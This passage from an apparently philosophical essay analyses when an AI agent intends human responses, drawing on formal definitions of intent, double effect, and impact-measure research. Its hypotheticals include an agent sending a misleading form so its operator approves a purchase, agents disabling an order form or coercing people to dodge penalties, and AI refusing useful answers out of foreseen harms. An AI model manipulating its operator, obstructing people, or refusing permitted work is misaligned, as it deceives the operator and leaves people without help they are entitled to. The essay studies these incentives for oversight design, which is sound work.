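As before, guaranteeing an outcome means fixing it at the value it would have had under the agent's own policy, but the guarantee can now apply on some days and not others. On a day when the cluster is coming anyway, guaranteeing it changes nothing, so condition 3 excludes that day. Days when the operator is willing to buy stay included, because the operator buys only if the agent reports. The agent therefore intends the purchase and not the cluster.

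The repair keeps what was right in the older account. Ward and colleagues show that whenever an agent intends to affect a variable in the earlier sense, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes in theirs. (They also tried a version based only on behaviour on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.)

### Causes and paths

An agent shouldn't count as intending a response that it doesn't believe it can influence. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition meets this requirement. Under it, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

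The definition of an actual cause refines the familiar idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy waits to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is an actual cause.

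The proof works the same way as in the cluster case. If an outcome would have been the same under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it in that setting adds nothing, and condition 3 removes the setting. The proof concerns the agent's beliefs, which may be false. An agent whose messages all go to a mailbox nobody reads can still intend a purchase, as long as it believes that the operator reads them.

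The theorem also leads to a condition that can be checked on the diagram without any numbers. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to the outcome variable and on to its utility. Otherwise, either the decision doesn't affect the response or the response doesn't affect the agent's utility. The presence of a path shows only that the agent might intend the response. Given any diagram with such a path, Ward and colleagues can find some equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome.

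In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already established the same path condition for another property, the *instrumental control incentive*. The test keeps the agent's best action but lets one variable behave as it would have after a different decision, with everything else unchanged. The agent has an incentive to control that variable if this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy. In the planned purchase, the agent reports but the operator behaves as if the agent had stayed silent. There is no purchase, and utility is 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 7.8, so the incentive is present.

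Their example also involves a human response. A system that earns utility from a user's clicks can get more of them by changing the user's opinions, because a path runs from its posts through those opinions to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then gains the system nothing, because no path runs from those opinions to its utility. A company could try something similar by scoring its scheduling agent on when the job would have finished on the existing machines.

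Intention and the incentive share a path condition, but intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns whether the agent's influence on a variable makes any difference to its utility, for better or worse. Everitt and colleagues consider an earlier account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others more refined than their incentive, because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal agent does.

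### Ashton's requirements

A consistent formula may still not match what people mean by intent. Ashton, working mainly from English and American criminal law, listed twelve requirements for any definition of intent that courts might apply to an algorithm. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven of them. Whether it meets the other five can be inferred fairly directly from how it works.

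| Requirement | Checked by Ward and colleagues? | Does their definition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is, or could be, aware of the result | No | Yes, the result must appear in its own model |
| It could have acted otherwise | No | Yes, there must be an alternative policy |
| It actually acts | No | Yes, only the policy it follows counts |
| Its action causes the result | No | Yes, in its own model |
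| It foresees that its action can have this effect | Yes | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary means to an intended end are intended | Yes | Yes |
| Side effects can be obliquely intended | Yes | No |
| Future results require a commitment to future action | Yes | Yes, it chooses a whole policy |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what it foresaw | Yes | Yes |
| The time of acting is what matters | No | Yes, if the model records its beliefs at that time |
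| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Yes, with a qualification |

The formula's one clear failure, on near-certain side effects, is deliberate because Ward and colleagues set out to capture only direct intent. Ashton (2021) deals with those effects separately in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*.

The qualification about success concerns failed attempts. Suppose the agent reports on a day when the operator is unwilling to buy, and the operator buys nothing. The operator would also have bought nothing if the agent had stayed silent, so the agent did not intentionally cause that outcome. An auditor who looked only at that day would miss the attempt. To find it, the auditor has to ask whether the agent thought the operator might be willing to buy, and whether it would have intentionally caused a purchase if the operator had been.

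Ashton's definition of direct intent is much broader than this list might suggest. It requires a choice, a result that the agent can observe or infer, a foreseeable causal link, and an aim. But the aim can be implicit, and it is enough that the agent could have done something less likely to cause the result. In the expected purchase, the agent foresaw that the operator would buy servers and could have stayed silent, so under this definition it directly intended the purchase. Ashton defends the implicit aim by arguing that courts do the same when they can't observe a defendant's thoughts, as when someone points a loaded gun at another person and fires. That is a sensible rule of evidence for such cases, but applied to an agent answering a question, it makes the narrow test almost the same as the wide one.

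### Four agents

The planned purchase is an easy case because 8.8 is more than 7.8 and every test gives the same answer. Three other agents show where the tests give different answers.

In the *expected purchase*, the agent cares only about delivering the report. Let R be 1 if the report reaches the operator and 0 otherwise. Delivery is worth 5 to the agent, so U = 5R − D. Reporting gives 4 and silence gives 0. If the purchase is guaranteed, silence still gives 0, which is less than reporting gives, so the agent does not intend the purchase. If delivery is guaranteed, silence gives 5, which is more than reporting gives, so the agent intends the delivery.

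The third agent has a *double motive*. It cares about both the job and the delivery, so U = 4 + 6P + 5R − D. Reporting is worth 7.8 + 5 = 12.8. Silence is worth 8.8 with the purchase guaranteed, 9 with the delivery guaranteed, and 13.8 with both. Silence is at least as good as reporting only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intends both outcomes under the definition of Ward and colleagues. (Strictly, guaranteeing delivery only on willing days is enough, at exactly 12.8, so condition 3 narrows the guarantee slightly, but the purchase is still part of it.) Yet the agent would have reported even with no chance of a purchase, since a report that leads to no purchase is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and silence only 4.

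The fourth agent is deciding whether to run the sales *forecast* that overloads the company's machines. The forecast is worth 5 to the agent, and the overload subtracts 7 unless the operator buys servers, which the operator is certain to do on seeing the queue. Suppose the new servers are of no other use to the agent. Running the forecast is then worth 5, and not running it is worth 0. Without the purchase, running it would be worth 5 − 7 = −2, so the agent runs it only because the operator will buy the servers. But guaranteeing the purchase would leave the value of inaction at 0, since without the forecast there is no overload to clear. Guaranteeing the forecast's result would raise that value to 5, because the agent would get the result without running anything. The smallest set therefore contains only the forecast's result, not the purchase. The case has the same structure as Kamm's party,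 and the formula gives Kamm's answer, that the agent doesn't intend the response.

The table shows whether each test picks out the purchase. The incentive column compares the agent's utility if the purchase does not follow with its actual expected utility.

| Agent | Guarantee test, purchase alone | Deletion test | Ward and colleagues' definition | Incentive condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned purchase | Yes (silence 8.8, report 7.8) | Yes (report 3, silence 4) | Yes | Yes (3, not 7.8) |
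| Expected purchase | No (silence 0, report 4) | No (report 4, silence 0) | No | No (4 either way) |
| Double motive | No (silence 8.8, report 12.8) | No (report 8, silence 4) | Yes | Yes (8, not 12.8) |
| Forecast | No (not running 0, running 5) | Yes (running −2, not running 0) | No | Yes (−2, not 5) |

In these cases the deletion test and the incentive condition use the same number, the value of the agent's action without the purchase. The deletion test compares that number with the value of the alternative, to see whether the agent would have chosen differently. The incentive condition only requires it to differ from the value the agent actually expects, so even an unwelcome response can meet it. Suppose that, in the expected purchase case, installing new servers costs the agent 2 units of utility. Reporting is still worthwhile at 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, but it would be worth 4 if the operator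 bought nothing. The purchase meets the incentive condition even though the agent would rather prevent it. The incentive condition is therefore best used for screening. If no path runs from a decision through a response to the agent's utility, an auditor can rule out both intention and reliance, provided the diagram is right.

### How far to trust the formula

Under the definition, the agent with the double motive intends the purchase. This may seem odd, because the agent had sufficient reason to report anyway and the purchase could simply be a welcome side effect. But when an agent already has sufficient reason to act, the definition counts a further benefit as intended if it is worth more than the agent loses by acting. Here the purchase adds 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, and reporting subtracts 1. If the servers improved the job by only 1 unit, the purchase would add 0.8 and would be a side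 effect. A software agent loses almost nothing by writing a report, so it would count as intending nearly any response from which it stood to gain.

One reply is that an agent with these utilities does pursue the purchase. Suppose the operator reads the report and hesitates. The agent already has its 5 for delivery, but it would still send a reminder if it thought the reminder had more than a one-in-six chance of producing a purchase, because a purchase adds 6 to its utility and sending the reminder lowers it by 1. This is the persistence that Bratman associates with intention. An agent that welcomed the servers but would never send the reminder isn't maximizing this utility function, so the function is the wrong model of it. The reply seems right, but it shows that the formula assumes the agent will act for whatever it values. A utility function has no separate place for something the agent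 would be glad of but does not act for, and the narrow test depends on that distinction.

The result depends on the model's arrows as well as its numbers. So far the decision affects the delivery and the purchase separately. Drawing the purchase as a result of the delivery would be more natural, since the operator buys after reading the report. But then guaranteeing delivery also produces the purchase on willing days, and silence is worth 5 + 8.8 = 13.8. Delivery alone is now enough, so the purchase no longer counts as intended, though the agent's values and beliefs about the operator haven't changed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met this problem with a student who values both good grades and the job they lead to. By their definition she intends only the grades. They solve it by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades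 themselves, so that she intends both the grades and the job. Likewise, a modeller could separate the report's arrival from the operator being informed, which is what the agent values, and the purchase would count as intended again. But an auditor who didn't already suspect the agent of seeking the purchase would have little reason to add the variable.

A small change to the forecast case also changes the verdict. Suppose that the new servers are worth 1 to the agent after the overload has cleared, because it can use them for other jobs. Running the forecast is now worth 6. Inaction is worth 5 with the forecast's result guaranteed, 1 with the purchase guaranteed, and 6 with both, so the agent now intends the purchase. Any lasting benefit, however small, has the same effect, unless running the forecast has drawbacks that outweigh that benefit. An auditor therefore can't decide whether the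 agent intended the purchase without knowing whether it places even a slight value on servers that it never needed for the forecast.

An agent can therefore intend a purchase without relying on it, like the agent with the double motive, or rely on a purchase without intending it, like the agent with the forecast. A company that wants to catch only agents that use the operator to get servers should start from Ward and colleagues' definition and agree on the diagram and the reference set in advance. If it also objects to agents that take on work only because someone else will pay to clear up afterwards, it needs the deletion test as well.

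## How should the human response be described?

So far we have treated the operator's purchase as a single event, represented by one variable in the model. But an operator who buys servers does several things at once. She clicks a button, authorises an order, commits the company's money and perhaps misunderstands what she has agreed to. An agent's plan might need only one of these. If the agent intends that one and merely foresees the others, the narrow test may attribute very little to the agent. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*, because the effects the agent merely foresees are so close to the one it intends.

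### Bennett's bomber

Philippa Foot posed the problem with a story that *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, water is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this argument but would find it hard to say where to draw the line.

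Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber in his 1981 Tanner Lectures. The bomber wants to frighten a government into surrendering, and for that the civilians need only seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. Strictly, he intends them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will die. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the *narrow conception* of an intended means, on which an agent intends an effect only under the description that explains how it helps. Since hardly any plan strictly requires that someone be dead, the doctrine would then condemn very few killings.

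*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives a simple answer: the bomber's chosen way of making the civilians seem dead is to make them dead, so he intends their deaths after all. It concedes that this won't work for more sophisticated cases. McMahan has another worry, about someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say she intends to stop him and merely foresees his death. But if killing the civilians is the bomber's means of making them seem dead, killing the attacker looks equally like her means of stopping him.

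### A click on "approve"

Suppose the company's ordering system releases an order for servers when the operator clicks "approve". The scheduling agent sends her the standard request form so that its job will finish on time. The first line gives only a job number, and the purchase appears on the third page. The agent predicts she will read the first line, mistake the request for a timetable change, and click. It didn't choose the form to confuse her. She approves nearly everything, and the agent expects she would have approved a clear request too.

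In this *misread approval*, the plan requires the click. It doesn't require the operator to misunderstand, and arguably it doesn't require her to authorise anything, since the system would release the order even if the key were pressed by accident. The agent still intends the servers to arrive, so a rule against obtaining servers fairly clearly covers the case. The closeness problem matters when a restriction refers to what people do or believe, such as "do not get staff to authorise purchases" or "do not mislead staff". Someone defending the agent could then reply that it intended only a click.

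### What comes with the means

One repair is to count an agent as intending anything that constitutes what it strictly intends, or is inseparable from it. Under the company's rules, the operator's click on "approve" *is* an authorisation, much as signing a contract is agreeing to it, so there is one event with two descriptions. McMahan points out that this isn't enough by itself, because people can intend an event under one description and not another. A bomber who doesn't know that his cousins are in the city intends to bomb the civilians but not his cousins. Unlike the bomber, though, the agent knows what the click does.

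It also helps to ask why the agent wrote to this person. It sent the form to the operator and not to the receptionist because the receptionist's click would have released nothing. The plan relied on the operator's authority, not just her finger. (Even the cat would have to walk across *her* keyboard.)

Her misunderstanding is not part of the click in the same way, because she could have clicked with full knowledge. This repair therefore leaves the misunderstanding merely foreseen, which seems right for the case as described. But if she would have refused a clear request, her misunderstanding produces the click, and the agent relies on it as a means.

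The repair becomes unstable if "inseparable" also covers whatever reliably follows. For example, the agent may be certain that the company will pay the vendor a month later and then cut another team's budget. Causal closeness comes in degrees, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection is a dilemma that remains unsolved. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) tries to answer the objection, which includes the claim that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify. A company can leave this dispute unresolved because it needs a rule only for the responses its restrictions mention.

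### Quinn's direct and indirect agency

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by dropping the question of whether the agent intended the harm. In *direct agency*, people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further its purpose through their involvement. In *indirect agency*, the agent either doesn't intend to involve them in this way or intends an involvement that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn held that direct agency needs a stronger justification. The terror bomber clearly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, which makes his agency direct whether or not he needs them dead. Quinn thought this was worse because the bomber presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

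On Quinn's version, we don't need to decide whether the agent in the misread approval intended an authorisation or only a click. Either way, the agent involved the operator in a way that served its plan, and as a result she approved a purchase she hadn't understood.

The best-known objection is that this category includes acceptable acts. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Shelly Kagan, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect usually treat his death as a side effect, but Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. The encyclopedia concludes that we should say the same when the soldier jumps, which makes an admirable act a case of direct agency. McMahan's example is a summons for jury duty, which deliberately involves someone in a trial and restricts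 her liberty. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that objecting to the mere use of people would implausibly make it wrong to benefit them as a means to an end.

These objections are much weaker against a test for attribution, because attribution doesn't imply wrongdoing. We can accept that the court brought about the juror's attendance, or that an agent obtained servers the company is glad to have.

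Fischer and colleagues give an example that is harder for Quinn's definition to handle. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting nearby. Jack invents a story about music at the coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack meets Quinn's definition because he deliberately involved Sam to further his own purpose, and Sam died as a result. Yet Jack never aimed at anything like Sam's death. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that helped Jack, which was Sam's absence from the library and not his drive. But that reply brings back the closeness problem, which Quinn's definition was supposed to avoid. The definition would again fail to cover the terror bomber, because what helped him was that the civilians seemed dead.

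The expected purchase has the same structure as Jack's case, but without the lie. The agent writes the report to inform the operator, she is informed by reading it, and she buys servers because of what she read. If we attribute everything that results from a person's useful involvement, we have to say that the agent obtained servers by answering a question. Quinn's version therefore suits attribution only if we attribute the involvement that served the plan and not its other results. That involvement was the operator's approval of the order in the misread approval, but only her reading of the report in the expected purchase.

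A description of the person's involvement can also be too exact. Fischer and colleagues imagine people who send Mary to fetch a box from a table of valuable books, without telling her that it contains a bomb. She carries it clear of the books and it kills her. In a second version, they ask her to put the books in a steel case, again expecting the bomb to kill her, but she forgets her instructions and carries the bomb away instead. Under Quinn's definition, the second version is indirect agency because she never did what they intended. Fischer and colleagues find it implausible that her mistake should make the senders' act easier to justify. Similarly, the operator might ignore the form and order the servers by telephone. An agent that wrote to her to get servers has still got them through her, so the description should be "the operator orders servers", not "the operator clicks".

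### Two revisions of Quinn

Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's two categories but compare them only when some harm is necessary to achieve the good, the harm is the least serious one possible, and the agent foresees it. They also change the rationale by defending an "independent right", whereas Quinn thinks intention only adds force to a right that the person already has.

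Requiring foresight excludes the original story of Jack and Sam, because Jack knew nothing about the driver. But Fischer and colleagues had already considered adding foresight to Quinn's definition, and answered with a version in which Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby. The case of the expected purchase also remains, since the agent foresees the purchase. If the harm in the misread approval case is the operator's misunderstanding, that case falls outside the comparison, because the agent could have prevented the misunderstanding without giving anything up by putting the purchase on the first line. The revision makes double effect more precise, but it doesn't help much with attribution.

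McMahan's revision is more useful. It applies when an agent intends to affect or involve someone in its plans, and it treats any of the following as tantamount to intending harm:

1. The agent strictly intends an effect on the person that is itself a harm.
2. The agent strictly intends an effect that it believes is a harm under another description.
3. The agent strictly intends an effect that it believes is sufficient, in the circumstances, for a significant harm or a high probability of one.

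The condition about other descriptions works well if we replace "harm" with "the response that the restriction mentions". The agent believes that the click can also be described as authorising a purchase, so the authorisation counts. The condition about sufficient causes doesn't work here. McMahan needs it for the terror bomber, who believes that bombs landing on people will kill them. But an agent that answers the operator's question intends her to be informed, and may believe that this is sufficient to make her buy. The expected purchase would then count, and the narrow test would differ little from the wide one.

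### Choosing the variables

The closeness problem also arises in formal definitions of intention, because someone has to decide which events get their own variables. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's analysis of the Loop case, only the collision is intended if the collision and the death have separate variables, but the death is intended too if a single variable covers both. They think a single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables.

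The same thing happens with the approval. In the planned purchase, the outcome is worth 10 with new servers and 4 without, making the request subtracts 1, and approval comes on 80% of days, so sending the form is worth 7.8. The agent intends the authorisation if not sending the form would be worth at least 7.8 with the authorisation guaranteed.

| Diagram | Value of silence with the authorisation guaranteed | Does the agent intend the authorisation? |
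|---|---|---|
| One variable for approving and authorising, which releases the order | 8.8 | Yes |
| The click releases the order, and the authorisation is a separate effect of the click | 4 | No |
| The click produces the authorisation, which releases the order | 8.8 | Yes |

Splitting "approves" from "authorises" can therefore change the verdict, but doesn't always. The choice between the last two diagrams depends partly on how the ordering system works. If the system checks that the person clicking has authority to buy, the authorisation helps bring about the order and belongs on the path to the servers. An auditor can find out whether the system makes this check without knowing anything about the agent's thoughts.

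Whether the agent intends the misunderstanding also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the operator would refuse a clear request. A clear request is then worth 4 − 1 = 3. If the misunderstanding were guaranteed, the operator would approve a clear request as often as the obscure form, and it would be worth 7.8. The agent therefore intends the misunderstanding, as long as the clear request is in the reference set. An auditor who compared the obscure form only with silence would miss this, because silence gives the operator nothing to approve and is worth 4 even with the misunderstanding guaranteed. This fits the view in *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2023) that intention always involves an alternative. The agent sends the obscure form rather than a clear one because the operator will misunderstand it.

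### Who should fix the description?

Describing the human response as the AI itself represents it is the obvious choice, because intention depends on what the agent believed and sought, but it would let us attribute fewer human actions to an AI with a cruder model of people. An AI that represented its operator only as a button that sometimes gets pressed would intend presses and never authorisations. Developers would therefore have a reason to leave the AI's model of people crude.

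An overseer who reviews the case afterwards can use a better description than the agent's. But the overseer knows how things turned out, and may pick the variables that give the expected verdict. People are also more willing to call an effect intended when they disapprove of it.

A list written in advance avoids this. The company could state that an operator who approves the form in any way counts as authorising everything it orders. The agent can then tell before writing which responses the restriction covers. But nobody can list every response, and an agent looking for servers may find one that isn't on the list, such as persuading a colleague in another department to lend some machines.

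It is probably best to let the agent's own plan determine *which event* it relied on and let the restriction determine *how to describe* that event. Only the plan can distinguish the planned purchase from the expected one. Beddor and Goldstein argue in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* that what an agent intends is relative to a question, and a restriction supplies one. If the rule concerns authorising purchases, the question is whether the operator authorised one, not which button she pressed. The list can settle the common cases. For the rest, the overseer can ask whether the agent knew that the event it relied on fitted the words of the rule.

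An agent with a crude enough picture of people wouldn't know this, so the company also has to tell it what its operator's approvals do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let an assessor of blame use the probabilities an agent should have had. Once the company has explained approvals to the agent, the agent has little ground to object if the assessor also uses the descriptions it should have had. A misunderstanding that the agent foresaw but did not rely on still falls outside the narrow test. The company can deal with that more easily by requiring every request to state the purchase and its price in the first line.

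## Should responses that are only foreseen also count?

The wide test, unlike the narrow one, attributes the operator's misunderstanding to the agent because the agent foresaw it. This is closer to how people treat one another, since "I knew it would happen, but I didn't want it to" is rarely a full defence. The trouble is that an AI that talks to millions of people can foresee many responses, and some of them will follow from almost any answer it gives.

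### Sidgwick on unwanted consequences

The classic argument for the wide test comes from Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*. He proposes that, for exact moral or legal discussion, an intention should include every consequence that the agent foresees as "certain or probable". He argues that we can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence by pleading that we didn't want it, either for its own sake or as a means, because if we act knowing that it will follow, we have chosen it along with the result we wanted. A man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive, but we may still judge his intention wrong.

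On this view, the agent in the expected purchase chose the servers when it chose to send the report. The wide test depends only on Sidgwick's claim that we are responsible for what we knowingly bring about, not on his definition of intention, which would erase the difference between the two purchases.

Sidgwick's remarks on mixed motives raise a separate problem for the narrow test. He borrows Jeremy Bentham's example of a man who prosecutes, out of malice, someone he believes to be guilty. If prosecuting is also the man's duty, he can still refuse to insult the accused or take unfair advantage, because only malice would prompt those things. But where malice and duty prompt exactly the same action, Sidgwick sees no way for him to act from one and not the other. An agent that owes its operator an answer and also wants the servers is in a similar position. It can leave out an alarming chart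 that it would have sent only to prompt a purchase. But if it would send the same plain answer for either reason, an instruction not to send it *for the sake of* the servers would not change what it does.

An agent that wants a response can also look for permitted work that happens to produce it. Suppose an agent could do any of twenty useful tasks, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being one that would lead the operator to buy servers. The chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If there is such a task, the agent can pick it and do it well, and the operator will buy the servers as a by-product. In principle the guarantee test can detect this choice, just as it detected the choice of a chart over an equally good table. But the auditor would have to include the other nineteen tasks in the reference set and know what each was worth to the agent. The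 wide test requires only the agent's forecast for the task it did, which makes it considerably more practical.

Sidgwick thought his definition left open whether, when a definite moral rule prescribes an act, we are responsible for all its foreseen results or only for those within a certain range. Telling the truth to someone who is entitled to ask seems a good candidate for the more limited responsibility.

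### One chance in ten thousand

A person who gives risky advice usually gives it to a few people, while an AI system may give the same answer to millions. Suppose an answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance, per conversation, of leading the reader to do something the AI may not do itself. Over ten million conversations, the expected number of such responses is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000.

If the conversations are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The chance of at least one such response passes 95% after about 30,000 conversations. Yet in any single conversation, the AI can sincerely predict that this reader won't respond that way.

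This doesn't show that the AI should withhold the answer, because the benefits grow in proportion to the harms as the number of conversations increases. But scale does change how much anyone can foresee. The response is a remote possibility in any one conversation, but it is almost certain to occur at least once if the AI gives that answer to everyone who asks. Applying the wide test can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about one conversation and about ten million identical ones.

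It seems better to judge the policy, since the AI gives the same answer each time for the same reasons. But an AI in one conversation may not know how many others are going on. The developer knows, and unless it tells the AI, only the developer can multiply the expected effect of one answer by the number of conversations.

### How well can an AI predict people?

How far the wide test reaches depends on how much an AI foresees. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on people's questionnaire answers, writing and choices. They then tested how well it could predict the rest of a person's record from part of it. Its mean accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models.

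Chiron did much better with groups. In 15 social science studies that it had not seen in training, it agreed with the human results on the direction of an effect 90.5% of the time. Its average error in the size of effects was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for general-purpose models. The developers ran these tests on their own model, but other work has found similar problems with simulated participants. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave off-the-shelf models the same survey experiment that people had taken. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. According to Ye and colleagues, Cui and others found in 2025 that simulated participants often show an effect where human participants show none.

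*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as predicting moves in economic games and answers to personality surveys. The general-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately than models trained specially on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ. Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured a model's knowledge by how much data a specialised statistical model would need to predict equally well. In a long-running survey of American households, the statistical model would need a lot of data for some economic variables and much less for others.

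An AI that writes to its operator can therefore probably predict which way its message will push people in general better than it can predict what this operator will do. That is another reason to apply the wide test to policies. Underestimating how much people differ is more worrying, because a model that does so will tend to miss the one reader in ten thousand who reacts differently. But all of this work used surveys, games and experiments, and people may react differently to messages from an AI they work with every day.

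Better prediction also makes the wide test stricter. If next year's model predicts a purchase that this year's model did not, the same report to the same operator becomes a breach. Someone who thinks knowledge brings responsibility may welcome this, but the test also lets an agent avoid attribution by making no forecasts.

### Clingy agents

The large number of people who read an AI's answers is a reason to count responses that are only foreseen, but it is also a reason not to. An AI that explains how to reset a password, or how much of a medicine is dangerous, can foresee that a few of its ten million readers will use the answer to hurt someone. If it must treat that harm as its own doing, it has reason to refuse nearly every useful question.

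Refusing doesn't always help, because people respond to silence too. An operator who gets no reply about a late job may assume the worst and buy twice as many servers. If the agent foresees this, the wide test attributes the purchase to it whether it answers or not. The only remaining option is to stop the operator from reacting, perhaps by hiding the order form or telling her that the vendor has run out of stock.

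The AI safety researcher Alex Turner described this problem in 2018, while working on *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. He called an agent "clingy" if it stops other people, as well as itself, from having effects. An impact measure needs a *baseline*, an account of what would have happened otherwise, and Turner found that the choice of baseline determines who is held responsible for human reactions.

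The simplest baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person then decides to break it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would still be whole, so the agent receives a penalty for the breakage. The agent therefore has a reason to guard the vase or restrain the person.

Turner then tried a baseline in which the agent does nothing but the person behaves as if it had acted. The person's reaction appears in both worlds and usually cancels out, but not for the vase, because the person could break it only after the agent had moved it. His last version therefore repeats the comparison at every step of the agent's plan, so that the agent is penalized for what it does but not for what people then do.

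This fixes the clinginess, but if human actions never count against the agent, it can avoid every penalty by threatening or coercing a person into doing the work. Turner concluded that there was a trade-off between penalising human reactions, which gives the agent a reason to take away people's freedom to act, and exempting them, which requires designers to assume that nobody can manipulate the people involved. He doubted that any simple formula could distinguish forcing someone to break a vase from doing something after which they choose to break it, without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

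The narrow test can distinguish them, because the coercive agent's plan relies on the breakage. Turner's measures compare only outcomes. But the narrow test treats honest persuasion and threats alike if both are means to the same result, so the judgement he had in mind is still needed.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Turner that penalising human reactions would not necessarily lead an agent to freeze people in place. She argued that controlling people is itself a large effect, so the same measure should penalise it, and the agent might learn to avoid undue influence instead. Turner answered that he didn't see how to count restraining people as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset the results of its own work.

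A rough calculation shows how far Krakovna's reply helps. In the expected purchase example, sending the report was worth 4 to the agent. Suppose the designers subtract 10 for any purchase that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, and that disabling the order form subtracts 1.

| What the agent does | Purchase 80% likely | Purchase 5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the delay | 4 − 8 = −4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
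| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the delay and disables the order form | 3 | 3 |

At 5%, the agent does best by reporting. At 80%, it does best by disabling the form. If the measure also subtracts more than 3 for interfering with the operator, as Krakovna suggests it should, the agent at 80% does best by staying silent. Her reply can therefore remove the agent's reason to control the operator, but the operator still gets no answer.

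In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a simulation in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. An agent that gains from keeping options open has a reason to push the sushi off the belt. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this reason, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. This works because the person isn't reacting to the agent. The server purchase happens because of the report, so the same comparison can't excuse it.

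Krakovna also explained on AXRP why she had given up on resetting the baseline after every action. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes the new baseline, so a burglar who walks in no longer counts against the agent, and closing the door counts as a change. Such a measure gives the agent no reason to prevent foreseeable reactions to its past actions, and some reason not to prevent them. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure without any information about what people value.

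### The paralysis argument

If we count every harm that other people do because of us, we may have to avoid doing almost anything. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) starts from the common beliefs that we have stronger reasons against doing harm than against letting it happen, and stronger reasons against harming people than for giving them benefits of the same size.

MacAskill and Mogensen then consider someone driving to the supermarket. Her trip slightly delays other drivers, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child is born. Everything that child later does depends partly on her trip, including any road deaths the child causes or prevents. She has no reason to expect more deaths caused than prevented, but those caused count for more, and the difference far outweighs the benefit of the groceries. She should therefore stay at home,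 and similar reasoning applies to almost anything else she might do. They compare her to someone who can earn a dollar by rolling magic dice that will either save a life or end one.

They consider this conclusion absurd and use it against the beliefs that lead to it. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that accepting this duty would not free anyone from paralysis. It also argues that people who believe in constraints on doing harm must accept paralysis only if they must also accept that having children is wrong, which most of them deny.

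The argument is relevant to the wide test even though it concerns effects that nobody can foresee in detail. The driver can foresee that *someone* will cause an accident because of her trip, much as a developer can foresee a thousand harmful responses without knowing whose they will be. If this general foresight is enough for attribution, the wide test leads towards paralysis, but if it isn't, the argument from scale fails.

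MacAskill and Mogensen reject the claim that we do no harm when the harm comes about through someone else's free choice, a claim that would block the argument and rule out the wide test. They describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and would buy from a competitor if the trader refused. The trader should refuse, although the killing would be the dictator's choice. The narrow test misses this grave responsibility because the trader's plan relies on the sale and not on the murders.

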